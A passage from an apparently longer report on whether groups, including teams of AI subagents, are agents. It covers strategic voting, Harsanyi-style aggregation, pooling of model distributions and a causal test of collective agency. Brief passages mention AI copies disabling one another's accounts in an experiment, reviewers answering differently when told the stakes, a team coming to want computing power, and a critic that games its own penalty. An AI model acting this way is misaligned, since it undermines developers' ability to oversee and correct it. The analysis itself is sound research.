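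List's evidence comes from social science. Economists model a firm as a single agent that maximises profit, and List says such a firm may fit their picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does. Scholars of international relations model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two players in a game. List also counts courts, universities and churches as group agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't qualify, because calling them an agent would explain nothing. Workers on strike don't qualify either, because their own aims explain what they do together.

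Unlike Dennett, List treats successful prediction only as good evidence of agency. The group must also meet his three conditions for being an agent.

An argument of this kind is only as strong as the theory behind it. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, points out that social science lacks theories like the best-established ones in physics, which have no serious rivals. Many social theories mention only individuals, so someone who finds group minds unbelievable can prefer one of those.

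### Useful fictions

People may be able to use the models that List cites without believing that group agents are real. According to Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, scholars who model states as agents usually don't think that states really are agents. They use the model because it simplifies the behaviour of a great many people.

In 2014, Pettit distinguished three versions of the view that group agents are fictions. In the first, held by the philosopher Anthony Quinton, ascribing an attitude to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to the members. In the second, held by Thomas Hobbes, a group speaks only through the person or committee it has authorised, and a committee speaks through its majority. The third treats group agency as a theorist's model.

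Pettit answers that, because of the discursive dilemma, a group cannot always adopt its majority's views and stay consistent. This is a good reply to Quinton and Hobbes, and Moen accepts that group attitudes are not always simple sums of members' attitudes. The reply is weaker against the third version, because a theorist's model need not summarise anyone's opinions.

Moen replies that individuals still control the result. If the members discuss how to resolve a contradiction, all the reasoning takes place in their heads. If they vote, whoever sets the agenda can often determine the outcome. Pettit's employees would keep their pay rise if the chair had them vote only on the pay rise, and lose it if they voted on the three reasons instead. Moen concludes that the explanation does not need a group mind. However, a chair who does not know how the employees will vote affects the result without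 being able to steer it, so setting the agenda does not always give the chair control.

### Members who vote strategically

Members can also take control by voting dishonestly. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, imagines a committee deciding whether to give a junior academic tenure, which requires being both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is both. B thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and C thinks the reverse. If they vote honestly on each requirement, the candidate passes both votes by two to one and gets tenure, even though B and C oppose it.

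B and C can foresee this. If they care most about the tenure decision, B will vote against the candidate's research and C against the candidate's teaching. If they care most about the committee's verdicts on research and teaching, they will vote honestly on those and would even vote for tenure to keep the committee consistent.

| | B and C care most about tenure | B and C care most about the reasons |
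|---|---|---|
| Committee votes on the reasons | No tenure | Tenure |
| Committee votes on tenure | No tenure | Tenure |

List and Pettit argue that a group has some autonomy because different procedures can turn the same opinions into different decisions. In Moen's example, the procedure makes no difference and the members' preferences fully explain the outcome. The same could happen in Pettit's company. If employee A falsely said that the danger was not serious, that reason would fail by two votes to one and everyone would keep the pay rise.

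Strategic voting can even produce a group belief that every member rejects. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions for other reasons, so they vote against every premise that might support cuts, and the party officially denies that emissions cause warming. An observer who treated the party as an agent would wonder how it had missed such obvious evidence. The example is a warning against inferring a group agent from a belief that no member holds, because the members' own aims fully explain the party's belief.

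One remedy List and Pettit suggest for strategic voting is to encourage a culture in which people approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones, though they admit it is hard to see how to create such a culture. Moen doubts that it would work, since most of the committee is pleased with the result of the dishonest votes. A better voting rule can't solve the problem either, because Dietrich and List proved that, under fairly mild conditions, only a dictatorship prevents people from gaining influence by misreporting their views.

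Moen concedes that if the members preferred to be honest, the procedure would determine the group's attitudes, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. His objection is therefore about how people behave and does not rule out group agents in principle.

Strategic voting also requires foresight. When the directors of the furniture company voted in January to keep prices low, they could not know that costs would rise and that their votes would eventually commit them to cheap wood. Strategic voting cannot explain a policy that results from earlier commitments whose consequences the voters could not foresee.

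### Groups that follow a rule

Even if everyone votes honestly, we have to find out what the group intends. We can learn what a prime minister intends by asking her, without examining her neurons. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that we cannot learn a group's intentions this way, because only its members can speak. To learn what a court has decided, we look at the judges' votes and apply the court's rule for combining them. Flanagan concludes that any group intention we can identify must follow from the members' attitudes by a rule.

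This reverses List and Pettit's conclusion from their work on voting. They and Flanagan agree that no acceptable rule guarantees that a group's intentions fit its beliefs. List and Pettit assume that group agents are rational and infer that a rule cannot always derive the group's attitudes from its members' attitudes, while Flanagan assumes that a rule can and infers that group agents are not always rational. A court can reach a verdict that contradicts its majority's reasons, and we still say it reached one. We expect it to be only minimally rational, such as by not preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

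List and Pettit suggest that a group could notice a contradiction in its provisional views and then vote on which view to revise. Flanagan replies that this procedure is just another rule, and that courts do not hold such a vote.

The weakest part of Flanagan's argument is the claim that we can identify a group's intentions only through its members' votes. We find out what animals want by watching them. Flanagan answers that behaviour may reveal anger but is unlikely to reveal a decision to ban a drug or offer a contract. That seems right for a single decision. But a regulator who had watched a company fight off every threat to its market share for ten years could identify the company's goal without knowing how its board votes.

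Even if Flanagan is right, a group can have a goal that none of its members holds. The employees' decision to give up the pay rise follows from applying a rule to their nine votes on the three reasons, but none of them wants to give it up.

### How later judges treat the Supreme Court

Flanagan's example is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could let residents of the District of Columbia sue citizens of the states in federal court. Five justices said yes, but they gave two conflicting reasons, and a majority of the Court rejected each reason.

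*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses court cases to test List and Pettit's theory. Suppose a majority of justices agrees on a ruling but splits over the reason for it. If the Court is a rational agent, the paper argues, its ruling must rest on some reason, and later judges should give that reason as much authority as the ruling. If "the Court" is only shorthand for a majority of justices, later judges should give more weight to the ruling than to the reasons for it.

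The researchers identified 16 such cases, partly with OpenAI's o3 model, and checked them by hand. For the 14 with citation data, they used GPT-5 to classify later courts' references to each ruling and each reason as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the balance of positive and negative ones.

| Compared with | Ruling did better | Tie | Ruling did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason in the leading opinion | 9 cases | 2 | 3 |
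| The rival reason of the concurring justices | 11 cases | 1 | 2 |

The median differences were small, about 0.03 on the researchers' score, but both were statistically significant. The evidence that the ruling tends to do better than *both* reasons was weaker (p = 0.073), and the ruling did so in only seven of the 14 cases.

These results are weak evidence against List and Pettit's view. The researchers derived the prediction themselves, and someone could believe that the Court is an agent without expecting later judges to give its reasons equal weight. The test also measures how other judges read the Court's decisions, and judges may count votes out of legal habit, whatever they think a court is.

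The same study contains a simpler and more damaging observation. Whenever scholars have found a discursive dilemma in the Supreme Court, everyone has treated the judgment most justices voted for as the Court's, even if it conflicted with the majority's views on the reasons. So the Court does not use the premise-based procedure, and it tolerates the kind of inconsistency that List and Pettit say a group agent must generally avoid. Companies might be more consistent, since they often have managers whose job is to make plans fit together, but the study does not cover them.

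### Who carries out a group's intention

A group that keeps its views consistent might still not have a mind. Pettit often argues that groups have to be consistent, because a party that contradicted itself would be ridiculed. Roth asks whether this is a problem for the party or for its members. If it is a problem for the party, Pettit has assumed from the start that the party has a point of view. If it is a problem for the members, each of them has a personal reason to keep the party consistent, and those reasons may explain what the party does without appeal to a group mind.

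On this view, each employee in Pettit's company opposes the pay sacrifice but also intends to go along with whatever the procedure produces. That second intention explains why they carry out a decision they all dislike. However, they would have the same intention whatever the group decided, so it does not mean that any of them wanted this particular decision.

Roth raises a further problem about intention. If you decide on Tuesday to go cycling on Saturday and nothing changes, you do not normally ask yourself on Saturday whether to go, because your intention has settled the matter. Suppose a group decides on something that Andre has to carry out. Pettit holds that individuals remain free to choose whether to act for the group. But if Andre can still choose whether to act, the group's decision has not settled the matter as an intention would.

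Roth argues that the group can't simply count on somebody else to step in if Andre refuses. There may be nobody else, and somebody would have to find the replacement and give them instructions, which raises the same problem again. It is also not enough for the group to predict that someone will act. We can just revise a wrong prediction, but someone who intends a result will look for another way to bring it about. A child who breaks dishes to annoy his parents, and finds that they are delighted to have an excuse to buy new ones, will try something else.

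Roth allows that groups might have intentions. He suggests that members might act directly on the group's intention, without first deciding for themselves whether to do so. A clerk who posts whatever is in the out-tray comes close to this.

### When the members are AI models

Moen, Flanagan and Roth make these arguments about groups of people. Applying them to teams of language models is an extrapolation, and some of the arguments carry over better than others.

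Strategic voting is probably less of a problem. A strategic voter has to care about the outcome and know something about how the votes will combine. A subagent that starts with a fresh context and a single question about security may do neither. Copies of one model also share their trained values, so they may have no private aims to pursue against one another. Developers can log the subagents' instructions and messages. They can also ask a reviewer the same question twice, telling it only one of those times that its answer will decide whether the product is released, and see whether the answer changes.

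These advantages can fail. A reviewer whose prompt tells it to get the product out by Friday has a reason to overlook a flaw. In Anthropic's experiment, the identical copies disabled one another's accounts, which shows that conflicting tasks can outweigh shared training. If their trained values bias all the copies against a product, they might all exaggerate its faults without communicating. Logs record what the models wrote but may not reveal why. Somebody still sets the agenda, usually the developer or the lead agent.

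Moen's concession implies that if AI reviewers answer honestly, three of them and a short program that counts their votes would count as an agent, because the group's procedure would determine its attitudes. But a system that delivers one verdict and stops has no lasting goal, so having honest members removes an obstacle to group agency but isn't enough to establish it.

Flanagan's argument applies most clearly when a program combines the models' answers, because anyone can read the rule in the code. When the agents only exchange messages, there may be no rule to read. Flanagan would then have to say that we cannot identify the team's intentions, while Dennett would tell us to look for them in its behavior.

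Roth's problem about Andre is less serious for AI teams. A subagent usually starts work when it gets its instructions, and if it fails, a program can start another one without any member deciding to find a replacement. Models can refuse, though, so the team's decision doesn't guarantee that its members will carry it out. Roth's other objection remains strong. If every model is prompted to support the team's decisions, the models' own tasks may explain why the team sticks to those decisions.

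### Who is responsible for a group's decision

The dispute has practical consequences when a group does harm. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company had terrible safety procedures, and one commentator called it "infected with the disease of sloppiness". Yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. On the definition List adopts, a gap occurs when an entity with only minimal agency does something that a normal person would have been fully responsible for doing, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

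List thinks that members are responsible for what their group does only if they knowingly and willingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. Suppose the three AI reviewers' system releases a product that injures someone, although all the reviewers were against release. An engineer designed the voting rule and a manager approved its use, so both bear some responsibility. Anyone who had read about the discursive dilemma could have predicted such a pattern of votes, so the engineer and manager would be wrong to say that nobody could have.

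The group can bear any leftover responsibility only if it can judge what is right and wrong and respond to that judgement, has the information it needs to do so, and has control over its choice. A hurricane is not to blame for the damage it does, and List does not hold animals responsible either, though he thinks they can be agents. He thinks well-run companies can meet these conditions, for example through compliance departments and ethics committees.

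He proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures to ensure they meet the conditions. Regulators could also require them to hold enough money or insurance to pay for any harm. For autonomous AI systems, he proposes either a similar licence or legal representatives who take over full responsibility. If neither is realistic but society still wants to use a system, he suggests strict liability, under which its owners or operators pay for any harm it causes even if they did nothing wrong. He also discusses an "ethical black box", a recorder like those on aircraft that would let investigators reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

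List discusses companies and AI systems separately, but a team of language models is both an organisation and an AI system. Even if a company is not fit to bear responsibility, its members usually are. The members of an AI team may not be, so it is more important to name a human or a company that will bear it.

Some questions of responsibility do not depend on whether group agents are real. Moen denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us explain or predict what they do, but he does not deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible. Under strict liability, a court could make an AI team's owner pay without deciding whether the team was an agent, but to blame the team itself, the court would have to find that the team had made a choice.

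## How far a combined goal can depart from the members' goals

A group can acquire a goal that none of its members holds by voting on reasons or, more simply, by compromising. Suppose two subagents must agree on one of three plans, and each scores the plans from 0 to 10.

| | Subagent A | Subagent B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan Y | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan Z | 6 | 6 | 12 |

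Subagent A wants X and subagent B wants Y, but a group that maximises the sum of their scores chooses Z. Neither subagent has the goal of maximising the sum, and each would rather the group adopted its own goal. The group therefore has a goal that neither member holds, but the departure is mild, because there is no plan that both members prefer to Z and the group cares only about what A and B care about.

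### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about how far a group's goal can depart from its members' goals. It concerns lotteries, such as an even chance of X or Y, and it has three assumptions:

- Each member maximises expected utility. That is, it values a lottery at the average of its scores for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group also maximises expected utility, using scores of its own.
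- The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If some members prefer the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

It follows that the group's utility for any outcome *x* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

U(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*, where every weight *a* is positive.

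The three plans show why. Suppose there is a fourth option, doing nothing, which both subagents score at 0. One lottery gives an even chance of X or Y, and another gives Z five times out of six and nothing otherwise. Each subagent expects 5 points from either lottery, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too. If the group values doing nothing at 0, X at 10*a* and Y at 10*b*, the first lottery is worth 5*a* + 5*b* to it. For the second to be worth the same, Z must be worth 6*a* + 6*b*, which is the weighted sum of the subagents' scores. The group's values for X and Y therefore determine its value for Z, and a similar pair of lotteries determines its value for any other plan. The weight *a* must be positive because A prefers X to doing nothing and B is indifferent. The same reasoning shows that *b* must be positive.

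Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, but later authors found several correct ones.

The theorem does not determine the weights. With equal weights the group chooses Z, but if A's weight is more than one and a half times B's, the group does what A wants.

A team can have a goal unrelated to its members' goals only if it breaks at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions. If two versions of Z differ only in how much computing power the team controls afterwards, and both subagents score both versions at 6, a team that meets the assumptions must be indifferent between them. Such a team could not want computing power for its own sake unless one of its members did, though it might still want it as a means to something its members value.

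Real groups will not respect unanimity perfectly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that small lapses allow only small departures. Suppose a group sometimes ranks an option below another that no member prefers, but never by more than ε on the group's own scale. Its utility function then stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum. For example, a team might value the two versions of Z at 12 and 13 because it gives an extra point for computing power. A weighted sum with a suitable constant would value both at 12.5, so it would never differ from the team's values by more than half a point.

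If a group has a strong goal of its own and otherwise behaves as Harsanyi assumes, there must be possible choices in which it would override all its members by a wide margin. This suggests looking for such a goal in those choices.

### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how AI researchers have used the theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. It notes that this requires those people to have common beliefs. Subagents that each see a different part of a job may not share the same beliefs.

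In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) studied groups whose members each have their own probabilities and utilities. He proved that, under some technical restrictions, such a group can satisfy a weak unanimity condition and still maximise expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and utilities, only by following one member, a dictator. Under a stronger unanimity condition, even following a dictator does not work.

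*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with two gentlemen who must decide whether to fight a duel. Each assigns a value of 0 to not fighting.

| | Value if the first man wins | Value if the second man wins | Chance that the first man wins | Expected value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Second man | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
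| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | −0.75 |

Both men want to fight, because each is confident of winning. A group that averages their values and their beliefs refuses.

Multiplying out the averages shows why the group refuses the duel. The group's value for the duel is the average of four numbers. Two are the men's own valuations, 0.10 and 0.85. The third combines the second man's values with the first man's beliefs and comes to 0.15. The fourth combines the first man's fear of losing with the second man's confidence that the first man will lose, and comes to −4.10. Neither man holds this last combination of views, but it makes the average negative.

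The group could respect the men's wishes by adding their expected values, 0.10 and 0.85, but it would then have no single view about who was likely to win.

The group's values are just the average of the men's, and its choice reflects the fact that they cannot both be right, so it has no strange goal of its own. Mongin called agreement like the men's "spurious unanimity". Dietrich gives another example, in which all the citizens of a state want to leave a union. Some want their state to be more open to the wider world and expect leaving to achieve this, while others want it to be isolated and expect that instead. So if a team of subagents does something that all of them oppose, we should check whether they disagreed about the facts before we look for a hidden goal.

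*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers people who may be too unsure of the odds to rank every option. If their tastes are diverse enough and their views of the risks differ even slightly, a planner cannot respect all their preferences and has to rely on one person's. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the condition that a group may rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does, which would directly rule out group preferences that no member holds. A group that meets this condition and the usual unanimity condition can respect everyone's preferences only if all its members share a single set of probabilities.

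Averaging beliefs also causes problems when a group learns something. Suppose the second man thought he probably had a better weapon, and both men then learn that he does not. If the group updates its own averaged beliefs, the duel becomes worth about 0.08 and the group wants to fight. If it averages the men's updated beliefs instead, the duel is worth −0.19 and the group still refuses. Because the two methods can disagree, such a group cannot reliably stick to a plan. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group avoids this problem only if it averages its members' values in the ordinary way, with or without equal weights, but combines their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities together.

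### Unfair coins and bad holidays

The premise-based procedure can lead a group to reject what all its members prefer, and so can a rule that is meant to be fair. Suppose Z is worth only 4 to each subagent, and the group chooses the plan that gives the worst-off subagent the most. It picks Z, because X and Y each leave one subagent with 0. But both subagents would prefer a coin toss between X and Y, which gives each of them 5 on average.

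This group's goal is equality between its members. Neither member shares that goal, and it makes both of them worse off by their own standards. The group is a better example of a goal that no member holds than the original compromise. However, somebody had to choose the rule. If a developer wrote it into the program because she cares about equality, then she holds the goal even though neither member does.

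A group can also override its members' wishes without checking what they are. Harsanyi assumes that members compare complete outcomes, but subagents often see only part of one. For example, one subagent might book the cheapest flight, another the cheapest hotel and a third the cheapest car. The flight lands at two in the morning, 100 kilometres from the hotel, and the car hire desk opens at nine. Each subagent sees only its own booking, and all three would reject this holiday if they saw the whole itinerary.

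The holiday is a failure of coordination rather than a goal, since the team would not look for another terrible flight if the airline cancelled this one. Still, the members' unanimous objections have no influence on what such a team does, so nothing would stop it from drifting towards an outcome they all oppose. Developers could reduce the risk by showing every subagent the finished plan and asking for objections, although this would take more time and computing power.

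### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) uses a similar method of adding utilities to study what might be happening inside a single model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Lee and colleagues treat any such distribution as an agent, and a high probability as a sign of what the agent favours. Because training rewards a model for the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct text, they use that logarithm as the agent's utility.

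Linear pooling and logarithmic pooling are two ways of combining agents. A linear pool averages the members' probabilities, which amounts to picking a member at random and letting it decide. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then converts the result back into probabilities that add up to 1. In effect, it takes a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. It also gives members something like a veto, because an outcome that one member considers almost impossible gets very little probability from the group.

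If we treat the scores for plans X, Y and Z as logarithms, A alone would choose X about 98 per cent of the time and Z less than 2 per cent of the time, and B would do the same with Y in place of X. A linear pool with equal weights would choose X and Y 49 per cent of the time each, whereas a logarithmic pool would choose Z 58 per cent of the time, even though neither member would often choose Z alone.

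Neither member benefits from this pool. Lee and colleagues count a member as better off if the group's choices score higher on average, by that member's own utility, than the choices it would make alone. A and B each average 9.9 when choosing alone and 5.6 in the pool.

In other cases, every member can benefit. Suppose two subagents are choosing a programming language. Both strongly favour Python, but the first also likes Rust somewhat, and the second likes Go somewhat. The numbers follow a construction that Lee and colleagues use in a proof.

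| | Python | Rust | Go | Average score for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.333 |
| Second subagent alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.333 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.561 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.204 |

Scores closer to 0 are better. The logarithmic pool is better for both subagents because it nearly always chooses Python, whereas the linear pool often chooses a language that one of them strongly dislikes.

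But each subagent would do better still, scoring −0.106, if it chose Python every time. The subagents can gain from the group only because, on their own, they choose at random according to their preferences and sometimes get their second choice. An agent that always picked its favourite could not gain this way. The result may be informative about language models, which often choose at random, but it is less so about agents that pursue a goal single-mindedly.

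Lee and colleagues also prove several limits on when members can benefit:

- If there are only two outcomes, two members with different views cannot both benefit. When they give Python 0.6 and 0.9, the logarithmic pool falls somewhere in between, so the first gains and the second loses. When they favour different languages, both lose.
- A linear pool never benefits some members without harming others.
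- Some sets of agents cannot all benefit from a logarithmic pool, whatever weights they use.
- An agent made of subagents can benefit from joining a group even though one of its own subagents is worse off.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents. The fact that a model can be described as a coalition is therefore no evidence that it contains one. They acknowledge that the subagents in their theory need not correspond to any recognisable persona or mechanism in a real model.

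### Committees with vetoes

Harsanyi assumed that a group can rank any two options, but a committee in which everyone has a veto may not be able to. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a committee that orders pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and they change their order only if neither objects, so they keep whichever they already have. They aren't indifferent between the two, since an indifferent committee would be willing to swap either way.

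Subagents A and B would behave similarly. If they started with nothing and someone offered them the three plans one at a time, they would accept the first and refuse the other two, so the order of the offers would determine which plan they ended up with.

The committee tends to keep what it has, although neither member cares about doing so. This tendency is fairly harmless to the members, because the committee never makes a change that leaves one of them worse off. Wentworth argues that financial markets work in much the same way, and that any system without circular preferences can be represented as a committee whose members have vetoes, at least if the system has finitely many options.

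Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees are stable. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and occasionally get a chance to swap it for another.

| | David's score | John's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
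| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto trading mushroom for anchovy, and David would veto trading anchovy for pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance to allow both trades, which together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni.

If one kind of offer is much more common than the other, this contract could be a bad deal for one of them. They can fix that by each giving up his veto only with a certain probability, set so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, a change they both like.

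When both men have given up these vetoes, the pair can rank all five pizzas. Their ranking is the same as the one we get by adding up their scores, so bargaining has made John and David the kind of group that Harsanyi described. This matters for the worry about accidental super-agents, because the members created the new goal out of self-interest, without needing anyone outside the group to design it. But they would only sign contracts that they expected to benefit from, so the new goal is still a combination of their own goals.

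Wentworth and Lorell point out that the argument assumes John and David agree about which offers are likely to come up. It also assumes that they plan ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. If they could plan ahead while trading, they might accept anchovy expecting to swap it for pepperoni later, and would not need a complete ranking. The contract must also be enforceable, or David could let John give up mushroom and then refuse to part with the anchovy. A developer could enforce a contract between subagents by writing it into their program, but subagents that only exchange messages would have to trust one another.

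A group that never ranks every pair of options still cannot depart far from its members' goals if it respects unanimity. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to members and groups with such incomplete preferences. Roughly speaking, the group then has a set of weighted sums of its members' utilities instead of a single one.

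### Treating a coalition as one more agent

Ideally, a theory of group goals would describe groups and their members in the same terms, so that a group could itself be a member of a larger group. The post *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety lacks a good theory of this kind. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not be enough, because a contract is not an agent.

Lee and colleagues' theory meets this requirement. A logarithmic pool of agents is another probability distribution, so it counts as an agent and can be pooled with other agents. If we replace a member with subagents that pool to the same distribution, and divide its weight among them accordingly, the group behaves the same.

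The theory achieves this by treating what an agent expects and what it wants as the same thing, which is a serious drawback. A weather program that gave rain a probability of 90 per cent would count as wanting rain. List's conditions for agency require separate states for beliefs and goals, and the duel shows why the difference matters. The two men's group refused to fight because of how their beliefs combined with their values, and neither alone could explain the refusal.

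Harsanyi, Mongin and Dietrich separate beliefs from values, but they ask what a group's preferences would have to be like if the group were a rational agent. We cannot use their theorems to determine whether a particular team of subagents is a rational agent. For that, we have to look at what causes the team's behaviour, which is the criterion Jørgensen and colleagues use to define a collective agent.

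## A causal test for when many agents act as one

A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block it as well as a plug made for the job, but the rock is not trying to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it. By contrast, a firm that has found the most profitable price for its product would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on this difference, proposing that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

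Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to groups. They ask whether we can replace a detailed model of a group's members with a simpler model of a single agent and still predict correctly what happens when circumstances change. This gives Dennett's intentional stance a mathematical form.

### Changing the rules and watching the response

The simplest example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it tries to go right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 per cent of the time if it tries to go left.

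Suppose someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left. A mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left once it has learned about the change. It should also choose left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides to the side it didn't choose. A mouse that chose right purely from habit would keep choosing right in both cases.

Experiments can also show whether the mouse wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Suppose the mouse now has the same chance of getting cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, so if it keeps adjusting, it must care about which square it reaches.

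These experiments need lasting changes that the mouse can learn about. Pushing the mouse sideways once, after it has chosen, doesn't change how it chooses.

### Games as causal models

With several agents, the best way for each to act depends on how the others act. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops causal games to represent this. A causal game is a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows showing which affect which. A second layer contains the "mechanisms" behind them, which are the agents' decision rules and the probabilities of the chance events. Arrows between mechanisms show what each agent takes into account when choosing a decision rule. For example, a worker and an employer might both consider how common hard-working people are.

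A solution to the game is a set of decision rules that fit together. The solution is a Nash equilibrium if each agent's rule is the best available to it given the other agents' rules. A game can have several Nash equilibria.

Jørgensen and colleagues use this framework to define an agent. Their definition combines a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, with a standard of rationality. The standard is usually "best response", which means choosing the rule with the highest expected score given everyone else's rules. A part of the system is an agent with that utility function if its rule meets the standard in all circumstances the model allows, not just the actual ones.

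This definition counts even Dennett's lectern as an agent, because every rule is a best response if a utility function gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that responds differently to the same inputs in at least some circumstances. That excludes the lectern and the rock, but it still includes a program that switches rules for no reason, because a constant utility function fits that program too. An observer must also check that the proposed goal predicts which way the behaviour will change.

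### When one agent can stand in for a group

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, studied how a simple causal model can faithfully summarise a detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues adapt their work to games and call the result a mechanised abstraction. To find out whether a group acts as one agent, we would do the following:

1. Build a detailed model with all the members in it.
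2. Build a simpler model with one agent in place of the group, and give that agent a utility function.
3. Specify how to translate outcomes and changes in the detailed model into outcomes and changes in the simple one.
4. Make a change in the detailed model, work out what the members would do, and translate the outcome.
5. Translate the change first, and work out what the single agent would do.

The simple model is a mechanised abstraction if steps 4 and 5 give the same probabilities for every change that has a translation. If *y* is a change to the detailed model, ω translates changes and τ translates outcomes, the condition is:

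P(τ(detailed outcome) after *y*) = P(simple outcome after ω(*y*))

If there are several solutions, the two models must agree on all of them. The abstraction is "strong" if every possible change to the simple model corresponds to some change to the detailed one. Without this requirement, we could use the simple model to draw conclusions about the group that nobody could check.

### A learner made of two parts

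To see how the test works, suppose the actor-critic program from the beginning of this report chooses headlines for a news website. It gets a reward of 1 if a reader subscribes and 0 otherwise. Readers open the article 80 per cent of the time if the headline is sensational and 20 per cent of the time if it is plain. The article is good, so half the readers who open it subscribe, compared with a tenth of those who don't.

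The critic predicts the reward for each headline, and its penalty is the square of its error, which encourages accurate predictions. If 42 per cent of readers subscribe, a critic that predicts 0.42 has an average penalty of about 0.24, while one that predicts 1 averages 0.58. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the headline the actor picks.

| | Plain headline | Sensational headline | Actor's choice |
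|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction, good article | 0.18 | 0.42 | Sensational |
| Critic's prediction, bad article | 0.09 | 0.06 | Plain |

Neither the critic nor the actor aims to get subscriptions. The critic would be perfectly accurate if it always predicted 0 and nobody ever subscribed. The actor follows the critic's predictions, so if a faulty critic gave the plain headline 0.9, the actor would choose it and the website would lose subscribers.

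Now suppose the website replaces the article with a bad one. Only 5 per cent of readers who open it subscribe, while the rate for those who don't is still 10 per cent. After retraining, the critic's predictions fall to 0.09 for the plain headline and 0.06 for the other, and the actor switches to the plain one. A single agent that wanted subscriptions would do the same.

This is true whatever the numbers are. If a headline gets readers to open the article with probability *s*, and readers subscribe with probability *r*₁ if they open it and *r*₀ if they don't, the critic predicts *s* × *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *r*₀, which is also the expected reward. The actor therefore maximises expected reward by choosing the headline with the highest prediction. In Proposition 17, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single reward-maximising agent is a strong mechanised abstraction of the pair.

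The proof assumes that the critic predicts accurately for both headlines, although its penalty depends only on the one that readers saw. For that to hold in practice, the actor would have to try the other headline now and then.

The proof also assumes that the critic takes the actor's behaviour as given. A critic that planned ahead could rate the sensational headline at 0, so that the actor never used it. This would lower the critic's penalty, because the plain headline's results are easier to predict, with an average penalty of about 0.15 when the article is good. The pair would then no longer maximise subscriptions.

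Finally, the simple model leaves out the critic. The proof covers changes to the readers, the article and the actor's choice, but nothing in the simple model corresponds to tampering with the critic. This matters for safety because a developer who wanted to correct a team of AI agents might well start by retraining or replacing one of them.

### The puzzle about incentives

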